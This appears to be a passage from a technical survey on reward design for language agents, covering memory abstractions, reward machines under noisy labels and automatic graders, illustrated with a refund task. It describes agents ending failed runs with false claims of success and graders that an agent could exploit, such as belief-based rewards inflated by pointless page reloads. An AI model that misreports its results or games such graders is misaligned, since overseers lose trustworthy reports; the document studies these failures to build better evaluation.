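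In the refund task, values lie between −1 and 1, so ρ is at most 2. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 2 × (0.02 + 0.018)/0.1 = 0.76. An agent that could have averaged 0.90 might average as little as 0.14, even though each prediction was nearly right. With γ = 0.99, which suits tasks of about a hundred steps, the bound is 7.96. The loss cannot exceed 2, so at these error rates the bound is uninformative for long tasks.

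Because only stopping earns a reward, the reward error enters once per episode instead of at every step, and the same argument gives a tighter bound of 2 × max(ε, γρδ/(1 − γ)), or 0.36 for γ = 0.9. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from δ, so in tasks with a single final verdict, tracking how the situation develops in the summary matters most.

An earlier paper, *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017), derived bounds for merging visible states that have nearly equal action values, or nearly equal rewards and transitions. Subramanian and colleagues say their own bound is tighter by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example. For designers who want a guarantee for the worst case instead of the average, *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that the loss is bounded in that case too.

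The simplest summary keeps only the last few steps. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025), in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, prove that the resulting error in value shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer. They assume that updating two different beliefs with the same action and observation shrinks the distance between them by at least a fixed fraction. If that fraction is a fifth, ten steps reduce the distance to 11 per cent of its initial size, and twenty steps to 1 per cent. Conversations often break this assumption. A customer may mention at the start that the card on file is closed and never bring it up again. Later observations won't reveal that fact once the remark has left the window, so the agent needs a window that reaches back to the beginning or a summary that keeps the fact.

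### Learning a compact state for a language agent

Nobody can calculate ε and δ for a language agent on a live website. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, instead judge a summary by whether the agent still succeeds when it sees only the summary. A short Python program φ updates the agent's memory m at each step:

mₜ = φ(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁).

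The program takes the old memory, the new observation and the previous action, so nobody has to store the raw history. The agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, does not change.

Chittepu and colleagues searched for such programs with a genetic algorithm. A language model altered existing programs or combined two of them. The researchers used a second prompt to compare failed episodes with the full-history agent's episodes and identify missing information. A program was acceptable if the agent kept at least 90 per cent of its full-history success rate and read less text than with the starting program. Among acceptable programs, the search favoured those that achieved high success with little text. The first program the model wrote was acceptable in only 2 of 10 task families. The ten searches used almost 6,000 episodes in total.

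Requiring only that the agent still succeeds is a loose criterion, and their Proposition 1 compares it with two stricter ones. Let J be the success rate with the full history and J_φ the rate with the program's memory. Let B(φ) be the expected total variation distance between the two agents' action probabilities, added up over all steps. Then

J − J_φ ≤ |J − J_φ| ≤ B(φ).

If B(φ) is small, the agent behaves almost as before. If |J − J_φ| is small, it may behave differently but succeeds about as often. If J − J_φ is small, it may also succeed more often. Every program that passes a stricter test at a given tolerance passes the looser ones, so the loosest test allows the shortest memories. The proof uses the fact that the probability of eventual success lies between 0 and 1, so changing the action probabilities at one step changes the success probability by at most the total variation distance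 at that step. These changes add up over the episode. The bound can be far from tight because an agent that searches the left cupboard first instead of the right one behaves quite differently but may find the plate just as often.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the programs in ALFWorld, where an agent does household chores through text, and ScienceWorld, where it carries out simple science experiments. The success rates below are averages over three runs on tasks that the search had not used. The last column compares the average amount of text the agent read per step.

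| Task family | Tasks | Success with full history | Success with program | Change in text read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 47 | 99.3% | 95.7% | −71% |
| Look in Light | 19 | 98.2% | 100.0% | −17% |
| Clean & Place | 46 | 69.6% | 73.2% | −53% |
| Heat & Place | 27 | 77.8% | 85.2% | −69% |
| Cool & Place | 34 | 74.5% | 72.5% | −70% |
| Two Objects | 29 | 92.0% | 88.5% | −7% |
| Lifespan | 12 | 86.1% | 91.7% | −48% |
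| Forces | 12 | 63.9% | 69.4% | +5% |
| Classification | 16 | 43.8% | 45.8% | −57% |
| Genetics | 12 | 69.4% | 86.1% | −38% |

The first six families are from ALFWorld and the last four from ScienceWorld. Over all 254 tasks, success was 1.7 percentage points higher with the programs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3. An average loss of more than about 2 points is therefore unlikely, but this is weak evidence about any single family, since some have only 12 tasks. In the Two Objects and Forces families, the search found no real abstraction, and the program just stores the last 40 steps. Forces episodes end after 40 steps, so both agents had the same information there and the difference in success is noise.

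The programs did more than shorten the text. An agent given only the most recent steps, cut to about the same length as the program's memory, had a success rate 10 points lower than an agent using the program. In Pick & Place, where only two steps fit, the gap was 25.5 points. The Pick & Place program lists the places the agent has yet to search and empties the list once the agent has found the object. The reduction in text also grows with the length of the task. In BabyAI, a grid world with episodes of up to 576 steps, the program cut the text by 95 per cent, with no statistically significant change in success over 50 tasks.

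Chittepu and colleagues hid one group of memory fields at a time from the agent to find out which groups mattered. Seven of the eight were necessary, including some fields that the agent never mentioned in its reasoning. In Clean & Place, hiding the record of which objects were already clean reduced the success rate from 73 to 4 per cent, because the agent kept washing the same object until it ran out of steps.

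A memory that suits one agent may not suit another, because one model may need to read a fact that another can infer. Chittepu and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the search for each new agent, although the ALFWorld programs worked about as well with a different model, Qwen-3.5-397B (success changed by −1.5 points, interval −5.9 to +2.5).

### Summaries that the agent writes itself

The agent can also decide what to remember. In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to maintain a summary called a belief state. It contains the user's request, a phrase describing the current stage of progress, the actions tried during that stage, the actions now available and a few saved observations. At each step, the model decides whether to save the last observation, updates the progress phrase and then chooses an action.

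On the eight environments of the AgentGym benchmark, this agent completed 81.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 65.4 per cent for the best previous agent trained on the same collection of trajectories. Most of that gain may come from a change in training rather than from the summary, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced actions that made no progress with ones that did. In tests on ALFWorld with a smaller model that saw the full history, the new training raised the success rate from 48.5 to 84.5 per cent. Adding the summary raised it to 90.0 per cent and halved the text the model read, although the model wrote about 70 per cent more.

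Jiang and colleagues point out that this belief state, despite its name, is not a probability distribution. After a "success" page, it might record "refund confirmed", whereas the belief calculated in the background section is 88 per cent. A reward designer cannot recover the remaining 12 per cent from the phrase. Training only on successful trajectories makes this worse, because the model sees few cases in which "confirmed" turned out to be wrong. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may adapt poorly to rare failures.

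With a program like those of Chittepu and colleagues, a designer can read the rules to see what it will delete. A model that writes its own summary can handle remarks no programmer foresaw, but its choices are harder to check in advance.

### When the measured reward is the wrong guide

All of these methods keep the information the agent needs to earn the measured reward. If that reward ignores something the customer cares about, an abstraction that meets these standards can delete information that the intended reward depends on. The information-state conditions allow this because the agent may forget any independent part of the state that does not affect the measured reward.

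Suppose one customer in five says at the start that the card on file is closed. The grader checks only that the ledger contains a refund. An agent with the full history asks for another card in 90 per cent of these cases, although it earns nothing extra for doing so. A search for a shorter memory then removes the remark, because the measured success rate stays the same without it. Say both agents get 95 per cent of refunds into the ledger:

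| | Measured success | Intended success |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 95% | 0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 93.1% |
| Compact memory | 95% | 0.95 × 0.8 = 76.0% |

The compact memory passes the test of preserved success perfectly, but 17 per cent of customers lose a refund that would have reached them.

Proposition 1 shows that requiring a small B(φ) would have prevented this. B(φ) depends only on the agents' behaviour, not on the reward, so it limits the change in any success rate, including the intended one that nobody measures. In the example, B(φ) is at least 0.171, so a designer who required it to be below 0.05 would have rejected the compact memory without knowing why the card mattered. The looser criterion allows shorter memories but lacks this protection. That is reasonable in ALFWorld, where the simulator can check whether the clean plate is on the table, but much riskier when the grader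 can check only part of the outcome.

Keeping the full history does not guarantee good behaviour either. If training continues with the same reward, the agent may learn to ignore remarks about closed cards, since asking for another card takes extra steps and earns nothing. A complete memory lets the agent act on the remark, but the designer has to include the card in the reward to make it do so reliably.

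### Testing an abstraction against the intended reward

A simple test is to take the record of a finished episode, change one fact and leave everything else the same, including the agent's actions. The designer then checks whether the change affects the intended reward, the measured reward and the agent's memory. Here is how this might turn out for a grader that checks only the amount in the ledger:

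| Fact changed | Intended reward changes? | Measured reward changes? | Memory changes? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of an internal comment | No | No | No | Leave it out |
| Amount the customer is owed | Yes | Yes | No | Add it to the memory |
| Whether the agent gave a required notice | Yes | No | Yes | Add it to the reward |
| Whether the card on file is closed | Yes | No | No | Add it to both |

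This only works for facts that someone thought to change. To find others, the designer can collect episodes that the abstraction treats as identical and ask reviewers with better evidence, such as bank records and a call to the customer, to score a sample of them. If the scores within a group differ by more than the reviewers' usual disagreement, the reward is missing something. The same comparison, applied to histories that leave the agent with the same memory, can reveal what it has forgotten.

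The designer should also run the full-history agent and the compact one on the same tasks and compare their intended rewards. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, about 70 reviewed episodes per agent give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 93 to 76 per cent. Detecting a smaller drop takes many more episodes. If reviews are expensive, the designer should start with tasks on which the two agents acted differently, because identical conversations and tool calls are unlikely to explain a loss.

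Chittepu and colleagues' method of hiding fields can help here, with two changes. Reviewers should score the results by the intended reward, since hiding a record of closed cards would not affect the measured reward. The designer should also restore deleted details one at a time and see whether the intended score improves, because hiding fields can only test what the memory still contains. The customer's own requests and warnings are good candidates to restore first. They are usually short, so keeping them word for word takes little space compared with the pages of tool output that the program removes.

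## Writing the task as named facts when the facts are uncertain

A designer can reduce a long episode to a few facts, such as "identity verified" or "refund recorded", and let the reward depend only on which of them occur and in what order. This is an abstraction like those in the previous section, but people can read and check it. Designers usually write it as a reward machine, which is a finite automaton. At each step, the machine reads the set of facts that hold, updates its internal state, and outputs a reward.

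### A machine for the refund task

A reward machine has a set of states U, a starting state, some final states, a set of named facts P, and two rules. If the machine is in state u and the facts σ hold, δᵤ(u, σ) is the next state and δᵣ(u, σ) is the reward.

Take the task "verify identity, then refund, then notify". It needs three facts, each of which holds only at the step when the event occurs:

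- V: the verification tool reports a match.
- R: the ledger records the refund.
- N: the customer receives a message about the refund.

| Current state | Facts at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | R | Failed | −1 |
| Start | V without R | Verified | 0 |
| Verified | R | Refunded | 0 |
| Refunded | N | Done | +1 |

In all other cases the machine stays where it is and gives 0. Done and Failed end the episode. A successful run might look like this:

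| Step | What happens | Facts | State afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up the order | none | Start | 0 |
| 2 | The verification tool reports a match | V | Verified | 0 |
| 3 | The refund tool times out and the ledger stays unchanged | none | Verified | 0 |
| 4 | A retry adds the refund to the ledger | R | Refunded | 0 |
| 5 | The customer receives the message | N | Done | +1 |

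If the agent instead pays the refund at step 2, it ends in the Failed state with a reward of −1. The machine's state serves the same purpose as the memory bit described earlier, so the reward is Markov over pairs (s, u) of environment state and machine state.

The machine is small enough to check completely. If each fact occurs at most once and no two occur together, there are 16 possible sequences. Only V, R, N earns +1. The seven with a refund but no earlier identity check earn −1, and the other eight earn 0. Those eight include V, N, R, in which the agent announces a refund before issuing it. A designer who thinks this deserves −1 can add transitions on N from Start and Verified to Failed.

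Linear temporal logic (LTL), another common notation, adds operators such as ◇ ("eventually") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. The refund task becomes (¬R U V) ∧ ◇(R ∧ ◇N), which means that no refund is issued until verification, and that eventually a refund is issued and followed by a notice. An LTL formula is only satisfied or not, whereas a reward machine also assigns numerical rewards.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that no method that works without knowing the transition probabilities can turn every LTL formula into a discounted reward machine with the same best policies. They also prove that no learning algorithm can bound in advance how much experience it needs for a rule that must hold forever, because an action that breaks the rule once in a million steps looks safe in any short trial. Neither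 result rules out a reward machine for refund episodes that end after a fixed number of steps.

### Where the labels come from

The labelling function L(s, a, s′) returns the facts that hold when action a takes the environment from s to s′. It takes the true state as input, so an agent that sees only part of the state may not be able to tell which facts hold. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that must not run a red light but has slush on its camera.

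In the refund task, V appears in the tool log, where both the agent and the grader can read it. R is a fact about the ledger, but the agent sees only the confirmation page. N may not appear in any record, since a mail server can accept a message that never reaches the customer.

If the grader can read the ledger and the agent cannot, the reward is correct, but the agent may lose track of the machine's state. If the grader, like the agent, relies on the page, labelling errors affect the reward too.

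### Tracking the machine without seeing the facts

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the general treatment of the first case in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. They compute the reward from true labels during training, but the agent never sees those labels and has only a fallible estimator M, such as a classifier or a sensor, that works from the history.

They prove that this problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, u). The choice of estimator does not change the best policy, because M only reprocesses a history the agent already has, but a good estimator can make that policy much easier to learn. Showing the agent the true labels can change the best policy because the labels, like the score display discussed earlier, carry information about the hidden state.

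Li and colleagues compare three ways to estimate the machine's state:

- Naive tracking treats the estimator's best guess about the facts as true and moves the machine accordingly.
- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state. The new probability of u is Σ b(u′) · M(h)[σ], summed over all previous states u′ and sets of facts σ for which δᵤ(u′, σ) = u.
- Temporal dependency modelling trains a model to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history.

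They call a method consistent if, with an ideal estimator, it gives the correct probability of each machine state after every history. All three methods are consistent when the agent sees the full state, but only temporal dependency modelling is guaranteed to be consistent when it doesn't.

The refund task shows how independent updating fails. Suppose the machine is in Verified and a "success" page raises the probability of Refunded to 0.88. The agent then opens a reliable view of the ledger and finds no refund. The correct probability is now 0, but independent updating keeps it at 0.88 because the machine has no transition from Refunded back to Verified.

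Li and colleagues tested the methods in a toy grid, two grid worlds with image observations and a simulated robot car. Outside the toy grid, they trained the estimators on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with true labels.

| Environment | What is uncertain | Naive | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Whether a cell holds gold or worthless pyrite | Often digs up pyrite and heads straight for the depot | Digs in the same cell again and again | Digs in several cells |
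| Traffic Light | The light's colour when the agent reverses through the junction | Reverses through, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Which chores are already done, until the agent goes in | Goes in and finishes the chores | Stays outside | Goes in and finishes the chores |
| Colour Matching | Whether a pillar is close enough to count as touched | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

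An agent using temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast as one with access to the true labels, and reached a similar reward. An agent with a general-purpose memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of the environments tested.

Naive tracking succeeded in the kitchen partly by luck. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already, so the tracker rounded down and marked every chore as not done, and the agent went in to look. The same rounding was dangerous in Traffic Light, because a grader that used it would reward agents for not looking. The light was red less than half the time, so the tracker recorded no violation when the agent reversed through without seeing it.

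The best method is also the most demanding because it needs histories labelled with the true state of the particular machine. Some transitions may also be too rare to learn. If one refund in a thousand triggers a fraud check, the check would appear about twice in 2,000 episodes.

### Ten looks at one page

Independent updating also goes wrong when the agent looks at the same thing repeatedly. Suppose the refund tool times out and the status page shows "processing". In past cases, 10 per cent of refunds with this status were already in the ledger. If the agent looks at the page k times and nothing changes, independent updating treats each look as a new 10 per cent chance that the refund is in the ledger, so the agent's belief that it is there rises to 1 − 0.9ᵏ.

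| Looks | Belief if looks are independent | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% |

As with the cached confirmation page in the background section, the later looks add no information.

The same arithmetic applies to a labelling model that answers yes or no. Suppose it falsely reports a recorded refund for 10 per cent of "processing" pages. If its errors were independent from one look to the next, 65 per cent of episodes would contain at least one false report after ten looks. If it always gives the same answer for the same page, only 10 per cent of episodes will contain one, but asking it ten times and taking the majority answer won't remove any errors.

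The 65 per cent would be right for ten separate attempts with a 10 per cent chance each, but many real cases lie between that and ten looks at the same situation. If each look after the first has a one-in-ten chance of showing a new situation, each of those looks adds only a 1 per cent chance of the event. After ten looks the belief should be 1 − 0.9 × 0.99⁹, or about 18 per cent.

This mistake explains two of the failures in the table of environments. In Gold Mining, digging twice in a cell with a 30 per cent chance of gold raised the tracker's belief to 51 per cent, although the second dig could not find anything new. In the kitchen task, the belief that a given chore was done grew as 1 − (2/3)ᵗ while the agent wandered outside. After ten steps it had reached 98 per cent, when it should still have been 33 per cent.

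If a grader rewarded the agent in proportion to such a belief, the agent would get 0.55 for nine pointless reloads of the status page. To prevent this, the designer can limit updates to cases where an action could have changed the fact or the evidence comes from a new source, such as the ledger instead of the page. In Gold Mining, Li and colleagues fixed the tracker similarly, by counting only the first dig in each cell.

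### Labels without hand-written detectors

Programmers usually write labelling functions by hand, using the simulator's internal state. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) instead train a classifier on examples to recognise basic facts, such as "at a red object" or "drawer open", and combine these facts in a reward machine. The agent then learns from rewards that the machine computes from the classifier's labels. The researchers use the true labels to prepare the classifier's training data and to score the finished policy, but the agent never sees them while it learns a task.

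They tested the method in two environments. GeoGrid is an 8 × 8 grid with coloured shapes, where they labelled 5,000 random trajectories. DrawerWorld is a simulated robot arm with drawers and boxes, where they labelled 350 trajectories they had steered by hand. The other methods in the table learned whole tasks, rather than individual facts, from the same data.

| Task | Learned facts with a reward machine | Best rival |
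|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Visit all six objects in a prescribed colour order | 0.94 | 0 |
| Visit three colours in order and avoid triangles | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Reveal the green box if a drawer hides it, then lift it | 0.61 | 0 |

One competing method used a reward model that was given the test tasks in advance. In DrawerWorld, it produced policies that scored highly under the learned reward but close to zero under the true reward. Learning facts separately avoided this problem because the same "drawer open" label applies to many tasks, including ones that never occur in the data.

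Random movements almost never open a drawer in DrawerWorld, so the machine alone was not enough there. The method also needed shaping rewards, which are small rewards for progress towards the next fact. Neither environment hides anything important from the agent, so these results are about learning what words mean and don't test how well the method copes with missing information.

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained classifier with a general vision-language model, Gemma-4-31B. The system keeps a belief over machine states that accounts for how often the model misses or falsely reports each fact. It also uses knowledge of which facts can be true together and which must come before others. If a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, a false "drawer open" label cannot advance the machine too early.

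The reward at each step is the change in the expected total reward so far. If the belief that the refund task is Done rises from 0 to 0.88, the agent receives 0.88. If later evidence lowers the belief to 0.30, it loses 0.58. Over an episode these rewards add up to the final expectation, so the agent cannot be rewarded twice for the same progress.

The tracking method mattered most in a simulated robot scene, where the vision model made the most errors. The figures are success rates in per cent:

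| Task | Naive | Independent updating | *RM-VLM* belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59 | 49 | 98 | 98 |
| Close and lock both | 16 | 13 | 53 | 97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 84 | 84 | 87 | 86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 53 | 44 | 73 | 72 |

Only the second task requires the model to recognise a closed drawer and window, which it does least reliably. The belief recovers less than half of the loss on that task.

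This update still treats each new label as independent evidence, so repeated misreadings of an unchanged scene can make its result wrong. The error rates also come from a fixed set of labelled trajectories. In the refund task, they would be wrong as soon as the agent switched to the batch queue, whose page always shows "success".

Parac, Ardon and colleagues also tested a reward based on the vision model's judgement of the whole task at once. The agent had to make three pickups in a fixed order in a 3D world it could only partly see. It succeeded 20 per cent of the time with that reward and 74 per cent with the reward machine. Further tests suggest that the machine helps mainly by keeping track of which steps are done. The vision model handled "red object or triangle" about equally well whether it was posed as one question or two. For "triangle, then circle", splitting the episode where the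 model's own labels marked the triangle raised the correlation between its progress estimates and the true order of events from 0.54 to 0.99.

### Learning the machine from experience

If nobody can write the machine down, an algorithm can try to infer it from recorded episodes. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) shows why inferring the smallest machine that explains the rewards may not be enough.

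In their example, an agent must fetch a key, enter a locked room with a toilet and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. It sees only the area it is in. The smallest reward machine has two states, "toilet not yet reached" and "toilet reached", because nothing else affects the reward. An agent with only this memory cannot tell whether it has the key. In the previous section's terms, the machine predicts the reward but not what happens next.

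Wu and colleagues therefore infer a second automaton, called a transition machine, which predicts the next observation. Their algorithm first builds a tree of all recorded label sequences, then merges branches as long as the merged states never predict different outputs for the same observation and action. With sufficiently complete data, the algorithm provably finds the smallest correct machine.

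The algorithm took 1.3 seconds in a 3 × 3 grid, while two earlier methods took 5.3 and 104 seconds. In a 5 × 5 grid, it took 56 seconds, and both earlier methods timed out. In a 25 × 25 grid with 1,000 recorded episodes, it found a reward machine with 2 states. When the researchers withheld the transition machine's state from the reward-machine step, the algorithm produced a reward machine with 218 states, because it modeled hidden changes in the environment as changes in the reward.

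The method assumes a deterministic environment and correct labels. A payment tool that fails at random breaks the first assumption. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, relax the second. They show that even one report from an accurate sensor can be weak evidence. Two cells of a 108-cell grid contain a coffee machine, and the sensor is right 99 per cent of the time whether or not coffee is present. When it reports coffee, the probability is

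(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

The system draws several possible label sequences from these probabilities and searches for a simple machine that explains most of them. Because the machine does not have to explain every sequence, it can ignore some errors. Agents using these machines performed about as well as agents using handcrafted ones.

But Parac, Nodari and colleagues assume that the learner knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. For the refund task, someone would have to check the ledger after every training episode. The method can then identify which steps lead to success, but it cannot replace the check. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which both the reward machine and the labelling function are unknown.

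### Translating instructions into a machine

Language models can also write the machine from an ordinary description. Parac, Ardon and colleagues had Gemma-4-31B do this ten times for each of 12 tasks. In 114 of 120 runs, the result gave the same rewards as an expert's machine for every sequence of facts. The other six were malformed, an error that software can catch automatically. When the model received the expert's list of facts, all 120 were correct. (The agents in their main experiments trained on the expert's machines, so the tests did not cover the whole chain from description to policy.)

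Those tasks were short commands whose phrases correspond closely to facts and their order. Results on engineering requirements are less reassuring. In *LTLGuard* (2026), 95.7 per cent of the LTL formulas that a compact language model produced from a plain prompt were syntactically valid, but only 68.5 per cent had the right meaning. Showing the model relevant examples and restricting its output to valid grammar helped most. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same gap between validity and meaning across this line of research.

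*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that models did better the more directly a requirement's phrases matched logical operators and named facts. This mattered more than length, and a long requirement with many facts could be easy if its structure was clear.

The instruction "Notify the customer after the refund" is ambiguous. It could require a notice after every refund, or it could only forbid a notice before the refund. Both readings give valid formulas, so a syntax check can't show which one is meant. A designer can choose by looking at two sequences: a refund with no notice, which breaks only the first rule, and a notice with no refund, which breaks only the second.

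A model can write the labelling function too. *ARM-FM* (2025) generates reward machines from task descriptions and, according to Parac, Ardon and colleagues, builds the labelling functions from the environment's source code. This approach suits a simulated payment system, but not a live one whose code the designer cannot read.

### Formal rules or plain-language criteria

A designer could instead describe success in plain language and have a model judge the whole episode. A reward machine has two main advantages over that approach. The designer can check separately whether a trained policy satisfies a logical specification, as Alur and colleagues point out, and the learning algorithm can use the machine's structure. In several of the experiments above, learning succeeded only when the algorithm used that structure. Those experiments used grids and simulated robots, though, so it is uncertain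 how much agents that work through text and tools would benefit.

The main drawback is that someone has to choose the facts, and the reward ignores any they leave out, such as the closed card in the previous section. A plain-language judge might notice the closed card without being told to check for it if the customer mentioned it in the conversation. Some requirements are also hard to label true or false, such as whether the message to the customer was clear.

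The reward values in a machine also have to be chosen carefully. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) avoids this choice by using an automaton only to rank trajectories, then learning a reward from many such comparisons. For example, an episode that reaches Refunded ranks above one that stops at Verified. The rankings still depend on the labels, so a false "refund recorded" label ranks the wrong episode higher.

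A mixed design is often the most practical for a language agent. Tool logs and database records can supply facts such as V and R, a model can answer narrow questions such as whether a message mentions the refund, and the machine can track the order of events. The designer can then measure each label's error rate separately by checking a sample against better evidence. If the machine often reaches Done while the ledger is empty, the designer can look up which label moved it there.

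## Automatic grading: what evidence a grader needs

An automatic grader (a program or model) can check a fact such as whether a refund was recorded against the agent's closing message, the tool log or the ledger, and these may disagree. A designer can improve the grader by giving it better evidence or by changing how it uses the evidence it has. Several studies from 2026 show how much each kind of change helps.

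### Five sources of evidence

| Source | What it shows in the refund task | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's final message | The claim that the refund went through | Whether the claim is true |
| The log, or recorded part of the trajectory | Tool calls, replies and pages, in order | Changes that no tool reported |
| Extracted text of changed files | The wording of a saved receipt | Layout, formulas and actions that changed no file |
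| The live end state | Whatever the grader finds by opening files and applications after the run | The order of events, and systems the grader cannot open |
| The system of record | The ledger entry | The conversation, and what the customer wanted |

The table lists evidence from least to most direct, but the later sources lack some of the information in the earlier ones. For example, the log can show whether the agent checked the customer's identity before paying, which the ledger cannot.

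The agent's final message is the weakest source of evidence. In the runs that Advani examined, nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks ended with a false claim of success, so a grader that relied on the message would reward those failures.

Programs that check the end state are far more reliable, but they can be too strict. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), people re-examined runs on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks whose test scripts inspect the final state. The reviewers found no failures among the runs that the scripts had passed. But of the roughly 159 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the scripts had failed, both reviewers judged 34 to be successes. One task was to identify a photo of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script had all the evidence it needed to grade the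 run correctly, but its list of accepted names was too narrow and left this one out.

The evidence a grader sees limits how accurate it can be, and the rest of its design determines how close it comes to that limit. A grader that sees only the confirmation page cannot get below the 14 per cent error rate given in the background section, and a badly designed grader can exceed that rate even with the ledger.

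### What a screenshot cannot settle

The result by Abrich mentioned in the background section expresses this limit formally for screenshots. Let Y be 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, let O be a screenshot, and let S be the visible state of the screen, such as its text and buttons. If the fact that decides success is off the screen, then

I(Y; O | S) = 0.

The left side is the mutual information between the outcome and the screenshot once S is known, meaning how much the image can still reduce uncertainty about the outcome. For any grader that uses only the screenshot, it follows that

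Pr(pass and failure | S) = Pr(pass | S) × Pr(failure | S).

In the refund task, 11.6 per cent of "success" pages appear without a recorded refund, so a grader that passes every "success" page wrongly rewards that share. A stricter grader that passes half of them, whatever visual criterion it uses, reduces false positives to 5.8 per cent of all "success" pages but also rejects half of the real refunds. It can avoid false positives only by rejecting every page.

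Screenshots can still be useful under this result, because S itself may be evidence, as the "success" page is.

Abrich also tested graders on recorded desktop runs. A small vision model that saw one frame had an AUROC (the probability that a grader ranks a random success above a random failure) of 0.523, where guessing gives 0.5. A similar model trained to compare the first and last frames reached 0.79 on four applications that were not in its training data. About 45 per cent of the silent failures remained undetectable because they concerned files, mail folders or settings that the frames did not show.

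### How false alarms add up

A designer might try to catch mistakes earlier by having a model, called a critic, check every step and stop the run when something looks wrong. Suppose the critic raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of correct steps, independently each time. The chance that it wrongly stops a faultless 25-step run is

1 − 0.95²⁵ = 72.3%.

Abrich recommends checking only the steps that change something, such as submitting a form or sending a message. A typical business workflow has one to three of these. With three checks, the chance of a wrongful stop falls to 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent.

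Errors that tend to occur together spoil fewer runs than the formula predicts, as with repeated looks at the same page. But in Abrich's test on 63 faultless desktop runs, a critic that checked every step stopped all of them, which is even worse than in the example. A smaller, calibrated model that checked only the state-changing steps stopped 17.5 per cent of the faultless runs, but it caught only 26 per cent of the 57 failed runs.

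A grader can skip steps that don't change the database without losing information about its final state. But it can then miss rule violations that leave the database unchanged, such as opening another customer's file.

The same arithmetic applies to a rubric, which is a written list of pass-or-fail criteria. If a grader has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting each of 104 criteria, faultless work would pass them all only 0.5 per cent of the time. A reward that adds up points for separate criteria is much less sensitive to a single grading mistake.

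### Four graders on banking tasks

BankerToolBench is a set of 100 investment banking tasks, such as building a valuation model in a spreadsheet. Each takes a junior banker about five hours. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared four graders on 24 of these tasks, with one agent run per task and 2,464 criteria in total. Two bankers opened the files and judged every criterion. They agreed on 92.1 per cent, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. The agent runs met 66.3 per cent of the criteria.

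The four graders have different access:

- AutoRubric reads the log, including every tool call and its output, but cannot open the files that the agent produced.
- Archipelago compares the file system before and after the run, extracts the text of changed documents and passes it to a model.
- Agent-as-a-Judge opens files with its own tools, following a workflow that its designers fixed in advance.
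- Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, works inside the agent's environment. It decides for each criterion which files to open and what code to run.

A grader that marked every criterion "met" would be right 66.3 per cent of the time but would find no unmet criteria. Dücker and colleagues therefore measure how well a grader finds unmet criteria, using the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). Precision P is the share of the grader's "unmet" verdicts that are correct, and recall R is the share of unmet criteria that it finds. A grader that marks every criterion "met" has an F1 score of 0.

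Gandalf and Archipelago compare as follows on the banking tasks. Costs are for one pass over all 24.

| Underlying model | Gandalf: F1 | Gandalf: cost | Archipelago: F1 | Archipelago: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | $9.81 | 0.852 | $46.73 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.883 | $14.00 | 0.742 | $20.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | $49.46 | 0.765 | $144.64 |

With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf also had a higher F1 and a lower cost than the other two graders. AutoRubric resends the whole log for every criterion, and with GPT-5.4 a single task cost $189, so the researchers stopped that test.

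They repeated the comparison on OpenClaw, a private set of 24 personal tasks such as booking appointments and messaging contacts, with 396 criteria. F1 and cost in this table are for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Grader | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, personal tasks | F1, personal tasks | Cost, personal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | 11.1% | 7.6% | 0.934 | $1.43 |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | 21.8% | 0.842 | $1.53 |
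| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | 19.8% | 0.827 | $12.12 |
| Gandalf | 9.2% | 5.3% | 0.955 | $7.68 |

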